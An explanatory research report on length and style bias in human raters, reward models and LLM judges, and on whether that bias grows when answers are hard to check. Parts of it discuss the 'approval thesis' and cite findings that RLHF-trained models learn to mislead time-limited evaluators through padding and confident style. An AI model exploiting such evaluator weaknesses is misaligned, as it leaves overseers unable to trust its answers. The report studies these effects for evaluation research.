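# Do evaluators rely more on length and style when answers are harder to check?

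## Length bias, and what makes an answer hard to check

Developers of AI assistants need to tell good answers from bad ones, both to compare their systems and to train them. Much of what assistants do, such as drafting a letter or explaining a diagnosis, has no automatic test, so developers rely on an evaluator's judgement. The evaluator may be a person, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) or a language-model judge (a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers). All three tend to give higher marks to longer answers and to answers with headings, lists and bold text. It is less clear whether this tendency grows as answers become harder to check.

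### From preferences to scores

Most preference data comes in pairs. On Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a user types a request, looks at answers from two models and picks the better one. A choice of this kind carries no number, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y). The probability that an evaluator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

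P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to the same prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

A reward model is a language model that outputs such a score. In the standard recipe, described in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training adjusts it until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that many scoring functions explain the same preferences equally well. If people mostly pick the longer answer, a score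 that rewards length may fit the data about as well as one that rewards the useful content that often comes with length.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train an assistant. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides it into two stages. Developers first train the reward model on recorded preferences. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. The reward model scores the answers in place of people because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

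Language-model judges don't need their own preference data. The developer writes the criteria into a prompt and asks an existing model for a verdict, which can be a mark out of ten, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), this method is appealing because expert graders are slow and expensive, while older automatic measures mostly count words shared with a reference text and miss much of what makes a story or a set of instructions work.

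### What length bias is, and how large the imbalance is

In the "lens model" from psychology, a judge cannot directly observe a quality such as informativeness and instead infers it from visible cues. A cue is any easily seen feature, such as length, headings, lists or a confident tone, that may or may not go with quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies this model to AI answers and analyses the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 of them. Features that the accompanying survey never asked about, including length, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities people had been asked to rank.

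An evaluator that uses length as a cue has a length bias only if it prefers longer answers more than their content justifies. Style bias is the equivalent for formatting, tone and other features of presentation. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias more broadly, including a preference for shorter answers if that preference is independent of quality. Length and style features are simple to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text.

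One way to separate length from quality is to hold correctness fixed and change the length, for instance by having a language model pad out a correct solution. Another is to leave the answers unchanged and group the pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter would have a length bias of 20 points.

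For the raw imbalance in preference data, the figure in circulation is 56 to 63%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite it as the share of cases, across open preference datasets, in which the chosen answer is the longer one. It goes back to Singhal and colleagues, who asked how often the rule "always pick the longer answer" would match the recorded preference in three datasets:

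- 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared long-form answers to questions;
- 59.6% in Stack, where the preference comes from upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site;
- 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model wrote both answers, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

So the top of the range does not measure human judgement, and the one dataset with dedicated human labels is at the bottom. More recent data from real users falls in between. Among 155,577 Arena preferences, Driss and colleagues found that the chosen answer was shorter than the rejected one in 40.3% of pairs, so the longer answer was chosen in at most 59.7%. By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, and that length was only weakly linked to being chosen.

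These are modest departures from an even split, and they do not by themselves establish a bias. Longer answers may win because they contain more of what the user wanted, and Driss and colleagues say their count cannot show whether length caused the choices. The same caution applies to language-model judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines how language models grade medical answers, found that a doubling of length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking on one set of questions. It compared answers to the same question graded by the same judge and controlled for which model wrote each answer, but not for medical content.

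### Hard to solve, impossible to settle, hard to check

"Harder" can mean several things in this debate, and the evidence is difficult to read until they are apart.

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Nearly everyone may fail to solve a competition mathematics problem whose answer is a whole number, but an evaluator with the answer key can mark a submission in a second. A completed Sudoku grid can be checked quickly against the rules, even without a key. For many other tasks, checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the example of multiplying two matrices, where checking the product takes essentially the same knowledge as computing it, and treats the recall of facts similarly. Checking can also be harder than solving. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that writing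 a piece of software may be fairly straightforward, while making sure that it has no security holes takes a full audit.

A model may therefore be able to grade answers to a question it cannot answer itself. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own step-by-step solutions to open-ended frontier mathematics problems. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. A model that approved every step would have scored exactly the share it had got right, so the higher scores reflect some real checking.

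A poem raises a different difficulty. An evaluator can count its lines, but no amount of extra time or expertise will produce the correct poem on autumn for comparison. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes the distinction formal. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the output that the request itself resolves, and divides whatever is missing into two parts:

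1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ.

Here R* is the ceiling. The term δᵣ stands for information that someone could supply, such as a missing fact or a clearer specification, and δᵤ for what has no fixed value because it depends on the reader or on taste. A factual question may have a large δᵣ and no δᵤ, so looking things up closes the gap. A poem has a δᵤ that nothing removes. This makes length bias hard to study, because if no answer is the right one, it is hard to say that an evaluator who picks the longer poem has made an error, or even that the extra length didn't help make the poem good.

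Here, an answer is hard to check when a particular evaluator cannot reliably tell whether it is right with the knowledge, tools and time it has. For example, someone with three minutes to read a long program cannot reliably tell whether it works, even if a decent set of tests would show this almost at once. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also takes the evaluator's resources into account, defining a verifier as an agent with a budget who can uphold an alleged error, reject it or leave it unresolved. Such a verifier may be able to check one disputed step of a 50-page proof without having the budget to check the whole proof.

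*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the time limit matters. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers could establish which answers were correct, using three to five people with no time limit for the passages and an average of 34 tests for each program. Even on answers from models that had not yet gone through RLHF, the timed evaluators were wrong 41 to 43% of the time on the passages and 31% of the time on the programs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

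Cases like these are the most useful for this question because a wrong verdict is easy to identify, even though the evaluator had little chance of avoiding it. They also show why a subject label such as "maths" or "chat" is a poor guide to how hard an answer is to check, since a teacher can easily check a sum that a small reward model cannot.

### Two claims about reliance on cues

One view is that evaluators rely more on cues as checking gets harder, because those who cannot follow the argument judge by whatever they can see, such as headings. Wen and colleagues seem to assume something like this when they write that overloaded people fall back on shortcuts and approve flawed answers that are assertive or verbose. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) offers a suggestive parallel. It tests models that answer multiple-choice questions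 about images, and finds that the length of an option acted as a cue to confidence and often outweighed the visual evidence when the distinctions were subtle. However, choosing an option differs somewhat from grading someone else's answer. The bias also persisted across models and datasets, and the paper attributes it to a statistical regularity learned in training, which fits the opposite view at least as well.

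The opposite view is that favouring length is a habit, which shows on easy tasks too. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing language models, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully and go by length, tone or formatting. For reward models, the best-known evidence comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which used grade-school maths problems and paired an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. The correct answer stayed the same, so an unbiased reward model should have picked it equally often at both lengths. None of the five models tested did so. An older one favoured the long version, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, marked long correct answers down.

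This is good evidence that length can change scores on problems most adults would call easy, but weaker evidence about problems that were easy for the evaluator. The older model, which had the classic bias towards length, did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions had their ordinary lengths. Grade-school maths was hard for it to check, so the first view would also predict its behaviour.

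Both views can be true. An evaluator might give length some weight on every question and extra weight on those it cannot judge, so evidence for one view does not refute the other. It would help to test the same evaluator on answers it can check and answers it cannot, varying length in both.

Much of the interest in this question comes from a broader claim, the approval thesis. It holds that sufficiently capable optimizers (systems or training processes that search for whatever scores well) will be able to fake human approval more easily than earn it. If so, training on evaluators' approval would tend to produce convincing answers rather than right ones when evaluators cannot tell the two apart.

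People cite length bias as evidence for the approval thesis because padding is about the easiest way to imitate quality. Adding words takes no insight, length is easy to measure, and RLHF tends to make answers longer. Wang and colleagues instead call style biases a "litmus test" for alignment, because developers who cannot control something so trivial have little reason to expect control over anything consequential. The approval thesis needs further premises about effort and capabilities, but it already matters whether evaluators rely more on cues when answers are harder to check. If they do, faking gets easier on the tasks where people most need an assistant they can trust. If their reliance on cues is a fixed habit, developers might be able to measure it on questions with known answers and correct for it before moving on to harder ones.

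## How an evaluator weighs length against what it can check

If longer answers to some kind of question tend to be a little better, evaluators should take length into account when they cannot follow the content, but they have little need to when they can. A simple statistical model shows how much weight length deserves in each case, and so how to tell when evaluators give it too much.

### The best estimate from a noisy check

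Suppose each answer has a true quality q, which the evaluator cannot observe. Across answers, q has average m and variance T (a measure of spread). The evaluator has two pieces of evidence about each answer. The check, x, comes from examining the content and equals q plus an error of variance S. The cue, y, is the answer's length converted to the same scale as quality, and it equals q plus an error of variance C. Quality and the two errors are independent of one another, and each follows a bell curve.

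By Bayes' rule, the most probable quality is the value of q that minimises

(q − m)²/T + (x − q)²/S + (y − q)²/C.

Each term penalises an estimate for straying from one source, and the penalty is steeper for sources with a small variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q̂ = (m/T + x/S + y/C) / (1/T + 1/S + 1/C).

The best estimate is therefore a weighted average of the prior expectation, the check and the cue. Each counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The cue's share is

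w = (1/C) / (1/T + 1/S + 1/C).

When the check is noisier, S is larger, and so is the cue's weight, w. With T = 1 and C = 4, w is about 0.05 when S is 0.25, 0.11 when S is 1 and 0.17 when S is 4. It never exceeds T/(T + C), here 0.20, because an evaluator who can check nothing still knows roughly how good answers usually are. As S rises from 0.25 to 4, most of the weight taken off the check moves to this expectation, whose weight rises from 0.19 to 0.67. So an ideal evaluator who cannot check much gives nearly every answer a mark close to the average, adjusted slightly for length.

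Economists use the same algebra for hiring. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) analyses a model in which an employer sees a worker's test score and knows the average skill of the worker's group. The best prediction of the worker's skill, q, gives the score a weight of Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(u)), where u is the error in the test. This weight is the ceiling T/(T + C), with a test score in place of length.

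Research on perception usually leaves out the prior. Someone who can both see and feel an object should rely more on touch when the view is poor. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* calls precision-weighting the most popular current theory of how people combine such cues. According to *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, people's performance in well-controlled laboratory experiments is often consistent with this theory.

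Language models do something similar, but less dependably. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate simple quantities, such as the ratio between two lines, from text, an image or both. When the researchers blurred the image in the line task, many models gave it less weight. GPT-5 Mini, however, gave the image too much weight in a maze task, even though it could work out the distances almost perfectly from text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that models gave the image too little weight. When two cues disagreed slightly, the average weight on the image, inferred from the models' answers, ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across models, against an ideal of 0.15 to 0.54.

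Setting a wage is closer to judging an essay than judging a line is. In *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, Altonji and Pierret (2001) followed the wages of 2,976 young American men. Employers could see how long a man had been at school but not his score on an armed forces aptitude test, which the researchers had. Over the first ten years of work, the effect of an extra year of schooling on the logarithm of wages fell from 0.083 to 0.060, or from roughly 8% to 6%. The effect of a one-standard-deviation higher test score rose from about zero to 0.069. Employers seem to have used schooling as a cue until they had seen the work. The evidence that the effect of schooling fell is not strong, because the drop is a little under twice its standard error.

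Researchers can't tell from the raw association between length and scores whether evaluators rely more on length when answers are harder to check. In the same data, when Altonji and Pierret did not let the effect of the test score change over time, the effect of schooling hardly fell. A worker's later performance, on average, confirms what schooling predicted, so schooling keeps predicting wages even after employers stop relying on it. In the model, an ideal evaluator's average estimate for answers of a given length is m + (y − m)T/(T + C), which does not depend on S. The raw association would therefore be equally strong on easy and hard questions, even though the evaluator relies much more on length for the hard ones. To detect the difference, researchers have to hold quality fixed, for example by padding an answer without changing its content.

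### Less time, more noise

A time limit affects S, the variance of the check. Suppose that each minute of reading gives an independent impression of the answer. Then S = k/t after t minutes, where k is the variance after one minute. With k = 3, S is 0.25 after 12 minutes, 1 after three minutes and 4 after 45 seconds. Length is visible at a glance, and in the example above, cutting the time from 12 minutes to 45 seconds more than triples the weight the evaluator puts on it. A harder answer has a larger k, and doubling k has the same effect as halving the time.

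This overestimates some evaluators. A voter who knows no chemistry may judge a proposed synthesis no better after an hour than after a minute. For this voter, S can't fall below a certain level without more knowledge or better tools.

It also matters who sets the decision time. In *Elapsed Decision Time Affects the Weighting of Prior Probability*, Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues (2011) had two people and four monkeys judge which way a field of dots was moving. Some displays were much clearer than others, and in some blocks of trials one direction was more common. The longer a decision took, the more the subjects favored the more common direction. The researchers proposed that slow decisions tend to come from poor evidence, so the time already spent is a clue to S.

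Dekel and Sagi (2020), in *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, found nearly the reverse. People judging the tilt of a briefly shown pattern favoured the more common tilt in the faster half of their responses but not in the slower half. Their ability to tell the tilts apart was about the same in both halves. The designs may account for the difference. The tilt task had one level of difficulty, so a slow response did not indicate a weaker stimulus.

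For the same reason, comparing quick voters with slow ones reveals little about time pressure. The slow ones may be more careful, or they may have harder answers to judge. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) has a similar problem in its analysis of 137,293 votes from the French government's comparison site. After a single exchange, a model with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 15.8% higher odds of winning. After several exchanges, the increase was only 3.1%. For length, it fell from 10.9% to 7.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Users who saw more of the two models may have been better able to check their answers, which would fit the theory. But users chose whether to continue, and the number of exchanges does not show how carefully they read. Assigning deadlines at random would avoid both problems.

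### Three meanings of "relying more"

The weight an evaluator gives to length may itself rise when answers are harder to check, as it does under precision-weighting. If it does, adding the same padding to an answer changes the evaluator's judgement more when the answer is hard to check than when it is easy.

When answers are harder to check, length can decide more cases even if its weight never changes. Suppose one answer in a pair is right and the other is wrong. Let discrimination, d, be the lead the right answer gets from its content, and let the cue weight, b, be the lead an answer gets from having the better style. Both are measured in units of the evaluator's noise, the random variation in its judgement. The probability of choosing the right answer is Φ(d + b) when style favours that answer and Φ(d − b) when style favours the wrong one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,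 an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. This is called a probit model.

With b fixed at 0.5, the results are:

| Checking | Discrimination | Accuracy when style favours the right answer | Accuracy when style favours the wrong answer | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 99% | 93% | 6 points |
| Hard | 0.25 | 77% | 40% | 37 points |

The evaluator gives style the same weight in both rows, half a unit. That rarely changes its choice when checking is easy, because the right answer is so far ahead. When checking is hard, half a unit is twice the right answer's lead, so the evaluator chooses correctly less than half the time if the wrong answer looks better. If the evaluator couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, the gap would be 38 points, so the hard case is already close to the largest gap this weight can produce.

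A widening style gap is therefore weak evidence that evaluators change how they treat style. To find out, researchers can convert the two accuracies back into judgements. If z is the inverse of Φ, and A₊ and A₋ are the accuracies with style for and against the right answer, then

d = [z(A₊) + z(A₋)]/2 and b = [z(A₊) − z(A₋)]/2.

Before rounding, both rows of the table give b = 0.5. The conversion works for any evaluator whose accuracy is known under both conditions, including a reward model, but when accuracy is near 100%, a small change in it has a large effect on the estimate of b. If the accuracy in the top-left cell were 99.0% instead of 99.4%, the estimate would drop from 0.50 to about 0.41.

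Reliance can also grow in the sense that style becomes more useful, relative to correctness, to a system in training. Suppose an assistant's answer competes with a plain, wrong one. If it is also plain and wrong, it wins half the time. Adding style raises its win rate to 69%, however easy the answers are to check. Making it correct instead raises the win rate to 98% when checking is easy but only 60% when checking is hard. A system rewarded for winning therefore gains more from correctness in the easy case and more from style in the hard one, even though the evaluator gives style the same weight in both.

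Under precision-weighting, the ratio of the cue's weight to the check's weight is S/C, where S is the check's error variance and C is the cue's. This ratio keeps growing as checking gets noisier, even after the cue's own weight has levelled off, and without any change in the evaluator's habits. For the approval thesis, this ratio probably matters most, together with how much effort padding and correctness each take to produce.

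### What each hypothesis predicts

The simplest hypothesis is that the evaluator gives style the same weight whether answers are easy or hard to check. A reward model might do this if training fitted a single weight to a mixture of easy and hard comparisons. That weight would be too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones. *How Prior Probability Influences Decision Making* (Huang, Hanks and colleagues, 2012) draws a similar contrast for perceptual decisions, between a model in which prior expectations add a constant amount to a judgement and one in which their influence changes over time.

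Precision-weighting makes the more demanding prediction that the product of d and b stays constant if noise in the check is all that makes an evaluator inconsistent, because d falls in proportion to 1/√S and b rises in proportion to √S. An evaluator whose discrimination falls from 2 to 0.25 should then have their cue weight rise from 0.5 to 4, and style would decide almost every hard case. The cue weight would keep rising even though length's share of the estimate levels off, because the noise the check adds to the estimate shrinks towards zero as the evaluator stops using the check. Someone who can check nothing but believes length is slightly informative should pick the longer answer every time they have to choose. Lapses of attention and other sources of inconsistency would make the rise in cue weight smaller.

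Psychologists have another explanation, attribute substitution. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Daniel Kahneman defines it as assessing one attribute by substituting a related one that comes to mind more easily. An evaluator who cannot tell whether a proof is valid may instead judge whether it looks valid, without noticing the switch.

This process ignores how informative the substitute is. In one experiment, psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W. and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. The sketch made him sound like a student in one of the smaller fields, but the researchers gave the participants reasons to distrust it. They should therefore have fallen back on the sizes of the fields, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with another group's rankings of how closely Tom W. resembled a typical student in each field. Kahneman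 adds that people who notice the discrepancy modify or abandon the intuitive judgement. This suggests that the weight evaluators give a cue jumps when they have no ready answer, rather than rising smoothly.

An evaluator may also count length against an answer. Some do so by default, possibly including the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, which gave long correct answers lower scores. With a fixed cue weight of −0.5, the style gaps in the worked example become −6 and −37 points.

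Discounting length can also be rational. The model assumes that the check and the cue have independent errors, but *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* warns that this may not always hold. Padding could easily break the assumption by making an answer look better argued as well as longer. If the two errors have a positive covariance c, the best weight on length has the same sign as S − c. An evaluator with a good check (S < c) should mark an answer down for length to correct for the flattering impression, while one with a poor check (S > c) should still mark it up.

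| Evaluator | Cue weight as checking gets harder | Style gap as checking gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores style | Zero throughout | Zero throughout |
| Has a fixed habit of favouring style | Positive and constant | Widens, up to a limit set by the weight |
| Has a fixed dislike of length | Negative and constant | Becomes more negative, up to a limit |
| Weights by precision | Rises smoothly | Widens more than under a fixed habit |
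| Substitutes an easier question | Jumps when no ready answer is available | Small, then large |
| Discounts padding it can recognise | Starts negative, then rises and may turn positive | Starts negative and may turn positive |

A fixed habit, precision-weighting and substitution all predict a wider gap on hard answers, so measuring the gap cannot distinguish them. Measuring the cue weight can distinguish a fixed habit from the other two. Distinguishing precision-weighting from substitution requires testing several levels of difficulty, or making length less informative and checking whether the evaluator responds.

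### Misjudged cues, ties and extra effort

Unlike the ideal evaluator, a real one may not know how informative length is. If length has an error variance of 4 but the evaluator thinks it is 1, the weight on length in the earlier example rises from 0.05 to 0.17 when S is 0.25, and from 0.17 to 0.44 when S is 4. The excess weight grows from 0.12 to 0.28, so the same mistake about length distorts its judgment more when answers are harder to check. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) made this kind of mistake when they took dense answers with many references to be good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

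Aigner and Cain doubt that employers could keep making mistakes like this, because competitors with more accurate beliefs would drive them out of business. A visitor to a comparison website, who votes and never learns which answer was right, faces no such pressure. Accurate beliefs are also hard to form, because the value of length as a cue depends on what the evaluator is comparing. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) finds that longer answers to the same question scored higher, but a model that usually wrote more than twice as much as another did no better overall. Zilinskas and colleagues report that on the French site, length was much more strongly associated with winning among short answers than among long ones.

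An evaluator with accurate beliefs can still have a length bias in the sense used here, because padding an answer raises its mark without improving its content. Evaluators may also fail to correct for a cue they know is misleading in a particular case. In Kahneman's example, people judge the distance of mountains partly by how blurred they look, and usually don't allow for haze even when they know the day is hazy.

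The evaluator in the worked example must also pick a winner, whereas many evaluators can declare a tie. Leaving ties out distorts the style gap. Suppose the evaluator calls a tie whenever its judgement is within half a unit of even, and researchers drop those cases. With the same cue weight of 0.5, the gap among the remaining verdicts is about 2.5 points when checking is easy and 49 points when it is hard, compared with 6 and 37 under forced choice. Dropping ties exaggerates the growth in reliance because the hard cases that remain are disproportionately ones that style decided. Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties, as earlier studies of style in arena votes did, so their estimates describe only the cases in which users picked a winner.

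Finally, evaluators can respond to difficulty by working harder. If someone spends four times as long on an answer that is four times as noisy to read, S stays the same and the model predicts no change in the weight on length. If they give up early, the model predicts more weight on length, because the answer is harder and they also spend less time on it. A study that lets people choose their own pace could therefore find rising, flat or falling reliance on length, even if all the evaluators follow the same rule. Recording how long each judgement took would help, but researchers also need to measure discrimination, because people can spend a long time on an answer without understanding it.

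## When a longer answer really is a better one

Someone who prefers a 400-word explanation of a tax form to a 50-word one may need steps that the shorter one leaves out. Measuring length bias therefore requires estimating how much the extra length helps, which varies from question to question.

### What the extra words contain

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability is the probability that an evaluator will accept the answer. It depends on such things as correctness, consistency and tone, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two:

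Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x),

where z is an answer to the instruction x. To test this, they had GPT-4 answer 805 instructions in several ways, then had GPT-4 compare each version with its ordinary answer. Pasting the ordinary answer three times added length but no information, and this version won less than half the time. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. A request for detail raised the win rate from 50% to 66%, while a request for brevity cut it to 16%. Human evaluators made similar choices, at 62% and 11%.

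So this judge did not reward length itself. It may still have rewarded unnecessary information, because information mass is measured as an entropy, which does not distinguish useful details from useless or false ones. For an instruction to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an analysis of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

How much detail is useful depends on the question. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a request for a simple explanation, where people tend to want some length, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where they just want the answer. Two existing methods of removing length from a reward model's scores lowered its agreement with human preferences from 62% to 59% and 58%. A model that learned from each prompt how much length should count reached 63%.

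This support is weaker than it looks. If people reward length too much, a reward model that corrects for their mistake will agree with them less often. Bu and colleagues also sorted their data into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so a question's group does not show whether it needed a long answer.

### Longer answers score higher, but wordier writers do not

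The August 2026 study *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* shows how easily a correlation can be mistaken for a length bias. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each of these six combinations of model and effort level then graded all six sets of answers three times, using the official answer and marking criteria where the examiners had published them. The six judges also graded a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, for a total of 3,456 verdicts.

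All six judges tended to give longer answers to the same question higher scores, with each judge's median rank correlation between length and score falling between +0.60 and +0.74. But Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's on average, at about 520 characters to 230, and their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 out of 1. At high effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538.

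A small example shows how a judge who ignores length can produce both results. Suppose a full answer to a question makes four points. A terse writer needs 100 characters per point and a wordy writer needs 230. Each submits three answers, which make one, two and four points respectively.

| Points covered | Terse writer's length | Wordy writer's length | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 230 | 25% |
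| 2 | 200 | 460 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 920 | 100% |
| Average | 233 | 537 | 58% |

For either writer, a longer answer is better because it covers more. In order of length, the six answers earn 1, 2, 1, 4, 2 and 4 points, a rank correlation of 0.72 between length and mark. This correlation comes from coverage, and one writer's wordiness weakens it but doesn't remove it. The two writers have the same average mark because they covered the same number of points, so the difference in their average length is only wordiness, which earns nothing.

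This is essentially the paper's explanation, and it is plausible, but equal averages don't prove that the judges ignored length. If Luna's answers were slightly better, a small bonus for length could have raised Sonnet's scores to the same level. No human marked the answers, and two model families provide only one comparison between a terse style and a wordy one. The blank sheet was the shortest entry on every question and always scored zero, so including it would raise the correlation. The paper leaves it out of the statistics on agreement between judges but doesn't specify whether it did so here.

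The judges also had an unusually easy task. On 12 of the questions, the study removed the marking criteria and then the official answers. Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answers as well cut the share of score variation that reflected real differences between answers from 0.89 to 0.63, and raised marks by 0.074. Judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread of marks fell to about a third of what it had been. The paper reports its length comparison only for grading with the full rubric, so its good evidence that judges can ignore wordiness is limited to cases where checking is easy.

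Comparing writers can also overstate the benefit of length. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote more were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The paper attributes this to the models' capability rather than to length, because GPT-5.5 came second with some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words each, and the experts' reference answers averaged 536 words.

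### Length as a sign of trouble

Harder questions get longer answers partly because they need them. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) finds that models generally do worse on problems with longer reference solutions. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), correct reasoning grew longer as a task required more steps. Incorrect reasoning was even longer, often because the model moved back and forth between wrong results.

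Models also write more when they are unsure. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models for the shortest possible answers to questions whose correct answers were only a few words. When asked for the size of a dataset, for example, a model replied that it was very large, but the correct answer was 3029. On a set of questions about research papers, wordy answers contained the correct words less often than concise ones, by up to 28 percentage points, even though the scoring did not penalise extra words. Measured uncertainty was also higher for the wordy answers. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) offers evidence that difficulty causes longer answers, since misleading information in the prompt produced much longer responses than helpful information did.

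Length can be a useful warning of error. *U-Space* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from three models on four benchmarks. The median wrong answer came with 1.3 to 4.8 times as much text as the median right one, most of it reasoning. A randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen right one about 68 to 70% of the time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that the same figure was 84 to 93% on one set of open-ended mathematics problems, but only 52 to 80% on multiple-choice questions.

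These figures mix questions together. Hard questions attract long answers and many mistakes, so length could predict error across questions without helping evaluators choose between two answers to the same question, which is the choice they usually face. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for this by sampling 16 attempts at each question from ten models and subtracting each question's average length and accuracy. Longer attempts were still less accurate for most models. The link was most consistent at the three hardest of six levels of competition mathematics. On easier questions, longer reasoning sometimes went with higher accuracy.

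In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by how often the model answered them correctly. Length made little difference on questions the model solved more than three quarters of the time or at most a quarter of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct attempt and lower for shorter or longer attempts. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a problem that people label hard may be one that a strong model solves about half the time. If a model nearly always fails, there are few correct answers to identify by length.

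Length itself probably doesn't cause the errors. *Re²* (2026), which sampled 128 attempts per problem, attributes long failed attempts mainly to early mistakes that the model seldom recovers from. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared attempts that followed the same plan and found that the link between length and accuracy nearly disappeared for models trained to reason. Models without that training benefited from longer solutions on grade-school problems, but not on a harder set.

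Most of this evidence concerns reasoning that an evaluator may never see. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), switching on a reasoning mode barely changed the median length of the final answer, except in the smallest model. Althoubi's result applies better to the answers evaluators read, because it was just as strong for models that wrote out a solution without separate reasoning.

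*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared biographies of different lengths. The share of correct facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. If the number of facts grew in proportion to the word count, the longer biographies had nearly five times as many true facts and more than eight times as many false ones. Whether the longer biographies are better depends on how much a mistake would harm the reader.

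There is therefore fairly good evidence that longer answers to harder problems are more likely to be wrong, at least in mathematics and for problems within the model's ability, but there is less evidence that longer answers to easy problems are more likely to be right.

### Why the same preference can do more harm

Even an unchanged preference for length can do more damage if right answers are less often the longer ones. Let p be the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer is longer. With discrimination d and cue weight b, as in the probit model above, the evaluator's accuracy is

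pΦ(d + b) + (1 − p)Φ(d − b).

With b = 0.5, this gives:

| Checking | No preference for length | Right answer longer in 60% of pairs | Right answer longer in 30% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = 2) | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Hard (d = 0.25) | 60% | 62% | 51% |

When answers are hard to check, a preference for longer ones helps slightly if the right answer is usually longer, but removes nearly all of the evaluator's ability to pick the right answer if it is usually shorter. An evaluator who knew that the right answer was usually shorter on such questions would mark long answers down. Relying more on length when the content is hard to follow is sensible only if longer answers still tend to be better on those questions.

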